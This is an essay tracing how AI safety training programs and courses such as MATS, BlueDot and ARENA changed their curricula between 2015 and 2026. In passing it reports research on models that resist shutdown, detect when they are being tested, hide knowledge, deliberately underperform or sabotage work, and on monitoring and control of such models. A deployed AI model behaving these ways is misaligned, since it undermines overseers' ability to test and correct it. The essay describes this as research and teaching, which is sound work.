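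The first full cohort, in summer 2022, had 31 participants and seven mentors. *SERI ML Alignment Theory Scholars Program 2022* (2022) names six of the mentors: Hubinger, Alex Gray, Beth Barnes, John Wentworth, Leo Gao and Stuart Armstrong. Participants were to read about a research agenda for four weeks, try out the work with a mentor for two, and spend eight weeks on research in Berkeley. The organisers thought the field was too young to have settled on an approach, so they wanted to support many agendas in case some failed. They also wrote that mentor time was their main constraint and that they would rather turn down a strong applicant than admit a weak one.

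Much of that summer's output was conceptual. In July, participants published posts such as *Training goals for large language models* and *Conditioning Generative Models for Alignment*, which discuss how language models might behave and how to use them safely. Johannes Treutlein worked with Hubinger on a paper about the risks of models that predict the world, and followed it with a mathematical paper about how to reward honest predictions when a prediction can affect the outcome.

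But MATS's *Summer 2022* also lists two experimental projects. Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins found words and word fragments that made GPT models behave strangely, including one that reliably produced insults. Bilal Chughtai and colleagues tested whether different networks learn the same solution to a problem. They trained small networks on group operations, which are rules for combining elements, such as doing one rotation after another. The networks all used the same general algorithm, but the details and the order in which they learned the parts varied.

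The next MATS cohort, in winter 2022-23, had 58 participants and 17 mentors. *SERI MATS Program Winter 2022 Cohort* (2022) lists both theorists, such as Soares, Wentworth and Vanessa Kosoy, and experimenters, such as Neel Nanda, Owain Evans and Hendrycks. Seven of the eight papers listed on MATS's *Winter 2023* report experiments on trained models. One describes a lie detector that asks a language model unrelated yes-or-no questions after a suspected lie and looks for a pattern in the answers. The eighth is Treutlein's paper on predictions. The list probably overstates how much of the cohort's work was experimental, because theorists in this field often publish forum posts instead of papers. Still, MATS was supporting a good deal of experimental work while its name included the word "theory".

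### Jobs, exercises and language models

One possible reason for the change is that employers wanted engineers. Redwood clearly wanted them, since it hired three participants and three teaching assistants from the first MLAB and made an offer to another participant, who declined. That was a lot for a class of 28 in which about two-thirds were students who couldn't start a job immediately. The evidence that hiring by AI companies contributed to the change is weaker. Shlegeris thought that other employers needed much the same skills, but neither MLAB nor ML Safety Scholars gave company vacancies as a reason for starting. MATS's *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams* describes a demand for "strong empiricists", but it was published after 2022, when the programs had already changed.

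Coding exercises are also easier to teach to large groups than research is. ML Safety Scholars admitted about 100 students with eight or nine teaching assistants, none of them professors, while MATS had one mentor for every four or five participants in summer 2022. This helps explain how programs grew, but it doesn't explain well why they chose machine learning. AI Risk for Computer Scientists had already reached many people through talks and discussions, and mathematics can be taught through exercises too. Online teaching also had limits. Woodside didn't have enough assistants to lead small discussion groups, some students kept their cameras and microphones off in those groups, and the staff suspected 19 students of plagiarism.

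The content of ML Safety Scholars drew more on a research agenda. Its safety weeks covered robustness, monitoring, alignment and systemic safety, the same four headings that Hendrycks and colleagues had used in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021). Two of his co-authors, Steinhardt and John Schulman, had also worked on *Concrete Problems*. The matching headings are good evidence that the program followed the agenda, although Hendrycks co-wrote the agenda and wrote the lectures.

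Language models best explain why the change came when it did. By 2022 a beginner could download BERT and GPT-2 for free and rebuild them, but neither existed in 2016. Adam Gleave, who leads the research organisation FAR.AI, says in his talk *AGI Safety* that the risks used to be theoretical because no system came close to showing them, and that this has changed since 2016. Newcomers also came to see the field differently. Conmy, in *Technical AI alignment*, a post about his favourite parts of MLAB, defined the subject as working with existing machine learning systems to find and solve problems like those that more powerful systems may have. That definition would have excluded almost everything MIRI taught in 2015. Even participants who did conceptual work at MATS in 2022 often wrote about language models, which neither a demand for engineers nor the convenience of coding exercises would explain.

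## What did introductory courses add and drop from 2021 to 2026?

Introductory courses also moved towards research on current AI systems, although they don't need research mentors. The best-documented course began in Cambridge, England, as AGI Safety Fundamentals, and BlueDot Impact later took it over. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most of the intellectual work people can do.) Between 2021 and 2026, its designers gave interpretability a week of its own, added AI control and evaluations, dropped agent foundations, and moved most of the governance material into a separate course.

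### A reading group in Cambridge

In 2020 the only regular AI safety activity in Cambridge was a group that discussed papers and blog posts. Its members' knowledge varied so much that newcomers got lost and stopped coming, while experienced members kept having to explain the same basics. That November Richard Ngo, then a PhD student at Cambridge, discussed the problem with Dewi Erwan, a local organiser, and offered to compile a structured reading list.

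Ten leaders of AI safety groups around the world tried out the course in early 2021, in two discussion groups led by Ngo and Evan Hubinger. Erwan expected about 50 applications for the next round, that summer, but more than 250 people applied, and the organisers accepted 168. Participants read for about two hours a week and then met online in groups of about five.

The people who ran the course founded BlueDot Impact in August 2022. At the end of 2023, they estimated that over 100 local groups were using their curricula to run courses, so a change to the syllabus could reach far more people than BlueDot taught directly.

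### The versions compared

The table follows three subjects through the versions and gives the main additions to each.

| Version | Interpretability | Agent foundations | Governance | Main additions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2021 | Half of a week on "other paradigms" | The other half of that week | One week | |
| 2022 | One week | Part of the last week | Part of the last week | Careers |
| February to April 2023 | One week | Alternative to the governance week | Default for the last week | A second week on scalable oversight |
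| March 2024 | One session | None | One session, on technical governance | |
| June 2024 | One session | None | One session, on technical governance | Robustness, unlearning and control |
| *Technical AI Safety*, 2025–26 | One unit | None | Separate course | Units on evaluations and on limiting harm |

In the 2021 version, Ngo treated interpretability and agent foundations equally, assigning two readings on each. Both were attempts to change how people do AI research. He gave more space to training models under human supervision, including what people now call scalable oversight, which means supervising AI on tasks too hard for a person to check directly. In one reading, a model summarises short passages of a book and then summarises the summaries, so a person can check each step without reading the whole book. Another proposed that two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question in front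 of a human judge, and that a debater who makes any false statement loses.

By the following year the two subjects were no longer equal. The core readings in Ngo's 2022 version took about 650 minutes over seven weeks, by his estimates. Interpretability accounted for 95 of those minutes (about 15%), governance for 50 (8%) and agent foundations for 25 to 30 (about 4%). For agent foundations, participants read one article on embedded agency and one of three short blog posts. Logical uncertainty, once a main subject of MIRI's teaching, was an optional ten-minute reading.

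The decline wasn't steady. BlueDot Impact ran the next round from February to April 2023, still using Ngo's content, and let discussion groups choose their last topic. *AI Safety Summary (Q1 2023 Cohort)* (Reynolds, 2023) lists about 80 minutes of material for governance, the default, and about 100 for agent foundations. A group that chose agent foundations therefore spent over three times as long on it as participants would have under the 2022 version. Reynolds led a group that chose agent foundations, although he would have preferred governance. BlueDot Impact's *AI Alignment (2023)* (2023) lists the two topics as separate units.

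When BlueDot next ran the course, in March 2024, it had dropped agent foundations. BlueDot Impact's *Template Session Plan* (2024) has sessions on learning from human or AI feedback, scalable oversight, mechanistic interpretability and technical governance. Participants also did more with real models, such as trying to get them to misbehave and browsing the features that researchers had found inside one. In June BlueDot added a session on robustness (resisting hostile inputs), unlearning (removing dangerous knowledge from a model) and control.

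By the end of 2025, BlueDot Impact was teaching a six-week successor, *Technical AI Safety*. In its evaluations unit, participants choose Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Meta and spend an hour studying how that company tests its models. BlueDot Impact's *Detecting danger* also includes a reading on why some models resist being shut down, and whether the cause is self-preservation or ambiguous instructions. In its 2014 agenda, MIRI had asked how to design an agent that lets people switch it off, but newcomers now study the same problem by looking at how existing models behave.

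The interpretability unit kept its subject, but its readings also became more practical. In 2022 participants read about how to visualize what individual neurons respond to and how the game-playing program AlphaZero came to represent human chess concepts. The current readings, in BlueDot Impact's *Understanding AI*, cover probes, monitoring a model's written reasoning, and auditing language models for hidden objectives. Most of them are about detecting when a model is doing something wrong.

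Other material moved into courses of its own. About half of the 2021 course covered the reasons for worrying about AGI. BlueDot Impact now strongly recommends that people take another course, *AGI Strategy*, before the technical one. Governance had been a separate track for some participants since summer 2021, and BlueDot now teaches it as a full course. People heading for policy jobs also learn about evaluations there. In a 2026 unit, *The Hugging Face Incident and the System Card*, participants read OpenAI's safety report on GPT-6 Astra and assess its evidence.

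### The designers' reasons

Ngo's notes to the 2022 version suggest why he gave agent foundations so little time. He wrote that it was less closely connected to existing systems than the rest of the course, and that people disagreed about how relevant it was to deep learning. Feedback may also have influenced him, since a few participants from summer 2021 had found the readings abstract or "philosophical" and wanted more about current machine learning. He still asked participants to discuss when mathematics had helped scientists understand something that used to confuse them, and whether those cases should make people optimistic about agent foundations.

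BlueDot Impact redesigned the course during 2023, but its published account of the redesign covers teaching methods and software, and doesn't explain why BlueDot removed agent foundations. The closest thing to an explanation is a BlueDot post about what the October 2024 course left out, which Longterm Wiki's *Not Covered* dates to 12 December 2024. In it, BlueDot calls agent foundations "in some ways [...] the basic science of alignment" and accepts that future AI systems may not resemble today's. It says it omitted topics because an eight-week part-time course can't cover everything. BlueDot had published almost the same list of omissions for the June course.

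BlueDot had to leave something out for lack of time, but that doesn't explain why it chose agent foundations. It also left out developmental interpretability, shard theory, cooperative AI and "model organisms", which are models that researchers deliberately make deceptive to study them. The interpretability unit later included a reading on model organisms, but agent foundations didn't come back. One bootcamp organiser who was thinking of starting a replacement course still found the removal reasonable. He thought that agent foundations was less urgent if AGI was coming soon, and that many beginners would spend the week wondering why they were learning it.

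A topic on a list of optional resources probably reaches few people. In *Curriculum development retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)*, Jones (2024) found that it was rare for more than 20 participants to read any given optional resource.

BlueDot Impact (2024) explained its additions in more detail. It said that robustness and unlearning were "actively pursued research agendas missing from the course", and that participants had asked about them. It also said that control had seemed out of place in the technical governance session, and that this course had seven sessions while most BlueDot courses had eight. The first reason is direct evidence that the designers were following the field's agendas, but the others show that a syllabus can also gain a week for ordinary organizational reasons.

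Participants' feedback influenced what stayed in the course but didn't decide it. *AI Alignment June 2024 course retrospective* (Jones, 2024) reports that participants found control the least relevant part of the new session. Jones considered dropping it, partly because there were few good readings, but it is one of the main topics BlueDot advertises for the current course. BlueDot also kept mechanistic interpretability, which had the highest-rated readings of any session in June 2024 but drew the most complaints, mostly that it was too difficult. One facilitator objected that the techniques in the course didn't help people see how to address the fundamental problems of alignment, a criticism that supporters of agent foundations would probably share.

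BlueDot Impact redesigned its courses in 2025 after OpenAI's o3, announced in December 2024, convinced its staff that AI was advancing too fast for the existing ones (BlueDot Impact, 2025). They interviewed more than 50 experts about questions such as how soon AI would pose major risks and how many resources it would take to control. They planned the new courses around five layers of defence: preventing the training of dangerous models, detecting dangerous abilities, constraining what models can do, withstanding attacks, and adapting society to AGI. Evaluations and interpretability come under detection, while agent foundations isn't among the examples for any layer. A plan for defending against systems that might arrive within a few years naturally favours work that people can apply to those systems.

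### Alignment 201 and MIT's course

Ngo still saw a place for agent foundations in teaching, and he included it as an option in Alignment 201, a more advanced reading list he published in October 2022. For two of its nine weeks, readers could choose between agent foundations, the science of deep learning, and "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of getting a model to report what it knows. Readers who chose agent foundations would spend far more time on it than the 25 to 30 minutes it got in his introductory course.

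The prerequisites were the introductory curriculum and courses in deep learning and reinforcement learning, or equivalent knowledge. Ngo also advised most people planning to work on alignment to get considerably more machine learning experience first. In Ngo's sequence, someone who wanted to study agent foundations would first learn how to train neural networks, whereas MIRI had taught decision theory to newcomers directly.

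Students at MIT run a course still called AI Safety Fundamentals. The eight-week summer version, described in MIT AI Alignment's *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026), has one week on control and scalable oversight, one on interpretability and evaluations, and one on governance and liability. Neither it nor the spring version has a week on agent foundations, and the two differ mainly in details. For example, the summer version covers "evaluation awareness", a model's ability to detect that it is being tested.

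MIT's course still teaches some of the ideas that MIRI and its allies spread, including instrumental convergence, the argument that an AI system with almost any goal would have reasons to seek power and avoid being switched off. Ngo's course taught this in 2021 through a chapter by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In these courses, at least, the simple ideas have lasted longer than the difficult mathematics, much as Yudkowsky had expected.

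MIT's syllabus isn't fully independent evidence, however. According to *Update on Harvard AI Safety Team and MIT AI Alignment*, the two universities' groups adapted an early introductory program from AGI Safety Fundamentals. The MIT organisers have updated their readings since, but they may have inherited some of Ngo's judgements about what a beginner needs.

### Courses without research mentors

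Courses need discussion leaders rather than research mentors. In summer 2021 the organisers classed 11 of their 28 facilitators as knowing about as much machine learning as a computer science undergraduate, and only four as having a PhD or professional experience in the subject. The 15 facilitators who returned feedback forms had read an average of 68% of the core readings before the course began, and spent between two and three hours a week on the course outside the sessions.

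In 2022 the organisers also expected a shortage of knowledgeable facilitators, but they didn't need a specialist for each topic. Reynolds's group studied agent foundations in 2023 with a facilitator who would rather have discussed governance. A shortage of research mentors therefore can't directly explain why BlueDot dropped the subject by March 2024. The current course is a weaker test of whether a shortage of experts affects the curriculum, because BlueDot now promises that an AI safety expert will lead every discussion, and experts are easier to find in some areas than in others. But BlueDot dropped agent foundations before it made that promise.

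The designers' judgement about which research mattered for current systems explains the choice of topics better than the availability of readable introductions does. It also fits Ngo's notes and BlueDot's reasons for its additions. Courses do depend on readable introductions. BlueDot wrote its own on scalable oversight because it couldn't find a good one, and it asked the public for better ones on mechanistic interpretability. But Ngo had found short blog posts on agent foundations, and BlueDot kept mechanistic interpretability even though many participants struggled with the readings.

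Mentors could still have influenced the courses indirectly. BlueDot helps its graduates get into fellowships such as MATS, so it has a reason to teach what mentors there work on. This is a less likely explanation for the first cut, because Ngo reduced agent foundations to less than half an hour in 2022, when several theorists were about to mentor in MATS's winter cohort. Indirect influence is harder to rule out for BlueDot's decision to remove the subject completely more than a year later.

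## Why did interpretability become the largest area, and why did its share fall?

Interpretability became the largest area at MATS mainly because beginners could start on it quickly, at little cost and with fairly little supervision. In winter 2023–24 it made up 44% of participants' research. MATS decided this was too much, and a year later only 23% of participants had mentors in the interpretability track. Oversight and control grew far more than evaluations, although several new organisations were hiring people to evaluate models. Interpretability was the largest area again in winter 2025–26, partly because the label had come to include work on models' written reasoning.

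### An experiment for a beginner

GPT-2 small, the smallest version of a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, runs on a laptop. Given the text "After Anna and Tom went to the shop, Tom gave a book to", it will probably continue with "Anna". A beginner can try to find out which parts of the network produce that answer. The obvious candidates are its 144 attention heads (12 in each of 12 layers), which carry information from one word to another.

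One method is activation patching, which means copying internal activity from one run of the model into another. Let *D* be the model's score for "Anna" minus its score for "Tom", and suppose that *D* = 3 on the original sentence. In a second run, the beginner changes the giver from Tom to Anna, so that "Tom" becomes the sensible continuation and *D* = −3. The beginner then repeats the second run but gives one head the output it had in the first. If *D* rises to 0, that head has restored

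(0 − (−3)) / (3 − (−3)) = 1/2

of the difference between the two runs, and is worth studying further. If *D* stays near −3, the head probably matters little, although another head may be compensating for it. Testing every head takes 144 short runs. In 2022 researchers at Redwood used related methods to find 26 heads that do most of the work on sentences like this one.

McDougall and O'Rourke (2023) wrote in *ARENA 2.0* that mechanistic interpretability suited newcomers because it gives quick feedback, needs little background knowledge or computing power, and has many open problems. They also thought it introduced people to much of what makes current alignment research difficult. But they attributed part of its popularity to the amount of teaching material, including their own. If so, the programs were helping to create the interest they were responding to.

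Neel Nanda produced a lot of that material. He wrote TransformerLens, a free software library for reading and changing the internal activity of GPT-style models, and in late 2022 he published a list of 200 open problems, graded by difficulty. A newcomer could pick a problem from the list and start the same day. Participants later built tools too. According to MATS, one person from the summer 2024 cohort co-founded Decode Research, which develops such tools.

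The open problems also gave Nanda a way to choose participants. For winter 2023–24, he asked applicants to spend about ten hours, and at most 16, on a small open problem and show him their progress. He took 30 people into a five-week online training phase, where they attended lectures, watched him do research live and worked in pairs on a two-week project. Ten of them went on to the main program. Another 14 people followed the training knowing they couldn't join the main program. Few theorists could have run a test like that, because feedback in their work comes slowly. David Dalrymple, another mentor that winter, asked applicants for their favourite formal definition of a stochastic hybrid system, a question most beginners couldn't attempt.

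### REMIX and ARENA

Redwood had already put a group of newcomers to work on interpretability in winter 2022–23, when it ran REMIX (the Redwood Research Mechanistic Interpretability Experiment) in Berkeley. REMIX participants tried to explain what small language models do, whereas MLAB had taught people to build models.

Participants could check an explanation with causal scrubbing, a method Redwood had developed. An explanation is a claim about which parts of a model matter for some behaviour and what information each part carries. To test it, the researcher replaces all the activity that should be irrelevant with activity from other inputs. The explanation passes if the model performs about as well as before, and a collapse in performance means the explanation has left something out. Participants could therefore find mistakes without waiting for a senior researcher's opinion. Redwood moved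 its research towards control in 2023, while ARENA was still building up its interpretability teaching.

ARENA's second session ran in London for six weeks from 22 May 2023. Its organisers drew on MLAB and a deep learning curriculum by Jacob Hilton, and they based much of the interpretability chapter on Nanda's public material. The table compares that session with the one in September 2025.

| Subject | May–June 2023 | September 2025 |
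|---|---|---|
| Basics of neural networks | 5 days | 1 week, optional |
| Transformers and mechanistic interpretability | 8 days | 1 week |
| Reinforcement learning | 7 days | 1 week |
| Training large models on many processors | 4 days | No separate chapter |
| Language-model evaluations | None | 1 week |
| Participants' own projects | Remaining days | 1 week |

ARENA's interpretability chapter took up a third of the taught days in 2023 and a quarter of the taught weeks in 2025. The chapter includes building a transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, so interpretability itself took up less than those shares. The program kept the chapter at one week in summer 2026.

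In 2023, McDougall and O'Rourke already thought that mechanistic interpretability took up too much of the course. They planned to add other ways of using a model's internals, such as changing its activity while it runs, and to give more attention to adversarial training (training a model on inputs meant to make it fail) and scalable oversight. Their plan didn't mention a chapter on evaluations, but ARENA was teaching one by autumn 2024. ARENA has since described evaluation skills as important for safety work, but that doesn't explain why it added the chapter when it did.

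Participants were still interested in interpretability. In 2023 they gave the interpretability chapter a median of 9 out of 10 for both intellectual challenge and structure, compared with 7 and 6 for reinforcement learning. McDougall and O'Rourke described four final projects, three of which examined the internals of models. One of the three investigated why a maze-solving network pursued the wrong goal, and another looked for signs of truthfulness in a larger version of GPT-2. After the spring 2025 session, 8 of 28 participants named interpretability as their favourite part and 3 named evaluations. That autumn, 8 of 27 said the program was too short, and a common complaint was that interpretability deserved two weeks.

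### The shares at MATS

MATS's figures cover more cohorts than any other program's, but they don't all count the same thing. The table lists summer 2025 twice, once by people and once by posters, so that each figure is next to a comparable one.

| Cohort | What the figure counts | Interpretability | Evaluations | Oversight and control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2023 | Final projects | About 20%, mechanistic only | About 33%, with demonstrations | Not given |
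| Winter 2023–24 | Participants' research | 44% | 18%, with demonstrations | 17% |
| Summer 2024 | Planned participants' research | 35% | 17% | 27% |
| Winter 2024–25 | Participants, by mentor's track | 23% | 22% | 31% |
| Summer 2025 | Named poster presenters, by track | 18% | 19% | 34% |
| Summer 2025 | Posters | 15% | 20% | 30% |
| Winter 2025–26 | Posters | 31% | 11% | 24% |

The rise in 2023 is fairly well supported. Mechanistic interpretability made up a fifth of projects that summer and 37% of talks the following winter. These shares measure nearly the same thing, because participants presented their final projects as talks. Nanda's stream alone had 10 of that winter's 63 participants.

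The 44% is a better starting point for measuring the fall than the share of talks, but the 23% a year later is based on mentors' tracks, so it misses anyone who did interpretability under a mentor in another track. In winter 2024–25, 18 of the 77 participants had interpretability mentors. For the share to reach 44%, another 16 would have had to be doing interpretability in other tracks. A few probably were, but 16 would be more than a quarter of everyone in those tracks. So the share almost certainly fell, though perhaps by less than 21 percentage points.

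Interpretability's share fell slightly further in summer 2025. MATS (2025) listed every poster from that summer with its presenters, and 16 of the 88 people named, or 18%, presented in the interpretability track. The previous winter's figure was 23%, and the two are reasonably comparable because both count people by track. MATS had added a security track in the meantime, and without its eight presenters interpretability's share would be 20%.

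Interpretability's share rose in the next cohort. MATS (2026) listed 17 of 54 posters (31%) under interpretability for winter 2025–26, more than in any other category. By the same measure, interpretability had been third the previous summer, with 11 of 71 (15%). Part of the increase comes from a change in labelling. Several of the new interpretability posters were about chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, and whether people can rely on it to catch misbehaviour. In summer 2025, MATS had placed at least five posters about written reasoning under evaluations or oversight and control. Counting those five as interpretability would have raised its share that summer to 23%, about half of the way to 31%. The rest of the increase looks real, although a poster by three people counts the same as a poster by one.

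The series is harder to continue after that because by summer 2026 MATS was using its broad "Empirical" track. MATS's *B1 — How many applicants made it to each stage?* (2026) shows that 107 of the 126 people who received offers that summer had chosen this track, though applicants could choose several. An internal classification of 34 streams open to empirical applicants put 8 in interpretability, 11 in dangerous-capability evaluations and 13 in oversight and control, with one stream in two groups. The classification left out Nanda's stream, which has its own selection process and has been among the largest. It also counted streams, not people, so it can't show whether interpretability's share of participants rose or fell.

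### A deliberate reduction

MATS reduced interpretability's share on purpose. After winter 2023–24, its staff concluded that mechanistic interpretability took up too much of the program and said they would make more room for evaluations, scalable oversight and control. They expected interpretability to remain the largest area in summer 2024, at 35%, because it still attracted the most interest from applicants and potential mentors. MATS describes the following winter's portfolio as "deliberately rebalanced" in the same direction. For that cohort, it accepted prospective mentors in interpretability at a lower rate than those in any other track.

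MATS could reason this way without thinking badly of interpretability. It still wanted to back many agendas, and with 44% of the research in interpretability, one disappointment there could have affected nearly half the cohort. It also considered where a mentor's participants would add most to the field. On that view, an area that already has good tools, many applicants and plenty of teaching material may need less help from MATS than a newer one.

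In an online discussion of the winter 2023–24 results, one person working in AI policy argued that the planned reduction didn't go far enough and that MATS still gave too much weight to interpretability and too little to governance. MATS staff had pointed out that participants were mostly interested in the research they were already doing. The critic replied that MATS chose both the mentors and the participants, so its own decisions had partly shaped those interests. That is a good reason not to treat applicants' enthusiasm as independent evidence of what the field needed.

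### The argument about usefulness

Much of the case for interpretability is that a model's behaviour may be misleading. A model might behave well in every test because it recognises tests, and behave differently once people rely on it. Researchers who understood its internal workings might detect this. But explaining how GPT-2 small handles a sentence about Anna and Tom is a much simpler task than checking a far larger model for hidden plans.

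In August 2023 Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who taught AI safety courses in France, went through the main arguments for how interpretability could reduce risk and rejected nearly all of them. He thought that other methods were better for most practical purposes, and that too many people in the field were working on interpretability. One of the discussion topics in Nanda's winter 2023–24 training phase was whether mechanistic interpretability is useful at all.

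Some of the strongest evidence for the sceptics came from Nanda's team at Google DeepMind. The team had invested heavily in sparse autoencoders, a tool for breaking a model's internal activity into meaningful pieces. If **a** is the list of numbers that represents the activity at some point in the model, the tool approximates it as

**a** ≈ *f*<sub>1</sub>**d**<sub>1</sub> + *f*<sub>2</sub>**d**<sub>2</sub> + … + *f*<sub>n</sub>**d**<sub>n</sub>,

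where each **d** is a direction that ideally corresponds to one concept, and nearly all of the *f* values are zero for any given input. A researcher can then look at the few active concepts. A linear probe is much simpler. It calculates a single score, **w** · **a** + *b*, and the researcher sets **w** and *b* using examples that people have already labelled, such as harmful and harmless requests.

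In March 2025 the team reported that detectors built from sparse autoencoders did worse than ordinary linear probes at recognising unfamiliar kinds of harmful request, and it gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority as a result. The comparison covered one kind of task, and probes only work when someone knows in advance what to look for. But practical tasks like this one were supposed to show the value of sparse autoencoders.

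Participants at MATS worked on both sides of this question in summer 2025. Lily Sun and Nick Jiang, whom Nanda supervised, found a different use for sparse autoencoders, analysing large collections of text by comparing datasets, finding correlations, and grouping and searching texts. Bartosz Cywiński trained three models to hide a piece of knowledge, then compared methods that examine a model's internals with methods that only question it. Andrew Qin and Tim Hua made two models that behaved differently when evaluated, then altered the models' internal activity so that they behaved during tests more as they would in ordinary use. Their result suggests that interpretability may be most useful for supporting evaluations, which are hard to trust if a model can detect that it's being tested.

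By 2026 Nanda called his approach "pragmatic". According to his stream description for MATS, he first asks what stands in the way of a good situation by the time AGI arrives. He then picks the problems that researchers can make progress on using today's models, and only then chooses a method. Possible projects include detecting deception and working out why a model did something worrying. Arthur Conmy's stream similarly measures whether interpretability techniques beat simpler alternatives on safety problems.

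The more ambitious programme also continues. In the same summer, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit in Berkeley, offered places to people with strong mathematical backgrounds to work on a systematic theory of how to explain neural networks mechanistically. One of the winter 2025–26 posters proposed a way to guarantee that an explanation of a model's internal circuits is faithful to what the model does.

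By then, interpretability had become harder for beginners to enter, at least at MATS. MATS's *A6 — Per-stream-cluster attribute profiles* (2026) compares applicants' scores with whether streams put them on their ranked lists. For interpretability streams, an applicant whose mathematics score was one standard deviation higher had about 3.2 times the odds of being listed, if the other scores were equal. Mathematics scores made little difference for dangerous-capability evaluations (about 0.9 times the odds) or for oversight and control (about 1.2 times). The interpretability estimate is rough because it is based on at most 41 successful applicants, and it excludes Nanda's stream. Still, these streams weren't looking for people whose main qualification was having finished the public exercises.

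### Evaluations and the organisations that hired for them

In 2021, few organizations hired people to evaluate AI models. METR, which tests whether AI systems can carry out long tasks on their own, began in 2022 as a team at ARC under Beth Barnes and became independent in 2023. MATS had announced Barnes as one of its mentors for summer 2022. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, started in 2023 under Marius Hobbhahn, a MATS alumnus. In *Apply to MATS Summer 2026*, he credits the program for Apollo's existence. The British government opened its AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute, in November 2023, and the United States soon set up its own. The large AI companies were also building evaluation teams.

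After ARENA's 2023 session ended, recruiters from OpenAI and Anthropic got in touch to ask about promising participants, and one participant joined an OpenAI evaluations team. When McDougall and O'Rourke discussed whether to run the program again, they considered whether there were enough suitable jobs and counted that hire as evidence that there were.

The evaluations chapter that ARENA later added has close links with employers. Participants choose a kind of harm that worries them, use a language model to write multiple-choice questions that test for it, and then build agents that attempt longer tasks. They run these tests in Inspect, a software library from the British institute. The guest speakers for that week included people from Apollo in both 2025 sessions, and one from the British institute in the autumn session. ARENA therefore taught the methods and software of organisations where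 its graduates might apply, which is good evidence that employers influenced the chapter's content. It also makes it likely that they influenced the decision to add the chapter.

Evaluations were also at least as easy to learn as interpretability. Participants in spring 2025 estimated that learning the evaluations material alone would have taken them 1.3 weeks, compared with 3.1 weeks for interpretability. Their average confidence in designing an evaluation rose from 4.2 to 9.0 out of 10. A beginner can test even a very large model by sending it questions over the internet, without the computing power to run it or access to its internals. By the time ARENA cut the interpretability chapter to a week, the area's practical advantages were therefore less distinctive than they had been in 2022.

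At MATS the link with employers is weaker. Evaluations and demonstrations already made up about a third of final projects in summer 2023, before either government institute existed. After that, evaluations stayed at around a fifth of the program until winter 2025–26, when they fell to 11% of posters. The number of people working on evaluations grew from about 11 in winter 2023–24 to 17 a year later, but oversight and control grew from about 11 to 24, although fewer outside organisations specialised in it. The boundary between the two areas is also vague. Some summer 2025 posters under oversight and control were about building realistic tests of whether a model would sabotage its work, and another organiser might have called them evaluations.

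MATS didn't mention vacancies when explaining why it wanted more evaluations research. In winter 2023–24, its participants generally liked the idea of working at a government institute or an evaluations organisation but preferred to continue the research they had started. The three employers they most wanted to meet at a careers fair were Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Nanda, who acknowledged his bias as a Google DeepMind employee, thought these were sensible choices for the interpretability participants because all three companies had interpretability teams, while METR and the institutes mainly did evaluations.

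The British institute later also hired interpretability researchers. Joseph Bloom, who advised ARENA participants on their projects in 2023 and then studied under Nanda at MATS, leads its work on model transparency. His team has investigated whether auditors can catch models that deliberately underperform in tests, which is as much an evaluations problem as an interpretability one.

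## How did governance enter programs built for technical research?

The technical programs added governance late, when newcomers could already enter the field through separate fellowships. GovAI opened one in 2019, more than three years before MATS had its first governance mentors. MATS then struggled to find more, partly because many of the people who could supervise were already busy with the specialist fellowships. MIRI, which taught newcomers decision theory in 2015, changed more completely than MATS. In 2026 it ran a fellowship on subjects such as how governments could verify a halt to AI development.

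### Fellowships that began with governance

The Centre for the Governance of AI, or GovAI, began in 2018 within Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and became independent in June 2021, according to EA Forum's *Centre for the Governance of AI*. In GovAI's first year, its director, Allan Dafoe, published a research agenda for the field. GovAI launched its fellowship in the summer of 2019. More than 250 people applied, and five took part. At the time, GovAI's researchers were surveying Americans' opinions of AI, studying export controls and technical standards, and proposing that AI companies promise to share any enormous profits they might make.

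GovAI's fellows spend three months on a governance project. GovAI's *Summer Fellowship 2024 Wrap Up* describes them as a mix of early-career people and established professionals new to the field. GovAI also has an applied track for work other than traditional research. The UK's AI Security Institute and other organisations proposed projects for this track in summer 2026, according to GovAI's *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Applied Track*.

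Students and researchers founded the Cambridge Existential Risks Initiative, later renamed ERA, in April 2021. At first it covered many threats to humanity's survival, including AI, pandemics, nuclear war and climate change. *Introducing the Insights of an ERA Forum Sequence* (nandini, 2023) described about 30 fellows spending eight weeks on projects with experienced mentors. By then, ERA had one manager for AI governance research and another for technical AI safety.

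The Horizon Institute for Public Service prepares people for government work. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* called it a "year-old nonprofit" in November 2023. Horizon's fellows know about AI, biotechnology or another new technology and work for up to two years in federal agencies, Congress or think tanks (Binghamton University, *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career*, 2026).

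By 2024 the American research institute RAND and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) had fellowships too. Some fellows moved from one program to another. Aris Richardson, for example, was an ERA fellow in 2023 and then became a technology and security policy fellow at RAND. IAPS's *2026 AI Policy Fellows* lists a bioengineer who is moving into AI safety and governance and an official who works on national security at the AI Security Institute.

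Beginners could also take an online course. In late 2021, *AI Governance Course* announced an 11-week program, citing the lack of any introduction that could reach large numbers of people.

### MATS looks for mentors

In a public discussion in 2024, Ryan Kidd, one of MATS's two executive directors, described its search for governance mentors. For winter 2022–23, MATS supported Richard Ngo, who had written the AGI Safety Fundamentals curriculum, and Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI development. Both declined to take anyone past the training phase. MATS also offered support to several other governance researchers.

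MATS approached seven hand-picked researchers about being governance mentors for summer 2023, and one was interested. It tried again for winter 2023–24 with little success. For the next two programs, it approached 25 people who worked on AI governance, policy or national security and asked them to tell their colleagues. Seven more researchers expressed interest. Four governance mentors took part in summer 2024, or six counting two who worked mainly on aligning AI with human values.

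Kidd thought governance mentors were scarce partly because GovAI, Horizon, RAND, IAPS and ERA were together making good use of the available people. He also suspected that MATS's reputation put some mentors off. MATS had "alignment" in its name, operated in Berkeley and had close ties to two communities there: longtermists, who give great weight to the long-run future, and rationalists, who gather around the forum LessWrong. Someone building a career in Washington might not want to be associated with either. MATS was therefore considering ways to support governance researchers without asking them to join those communities.

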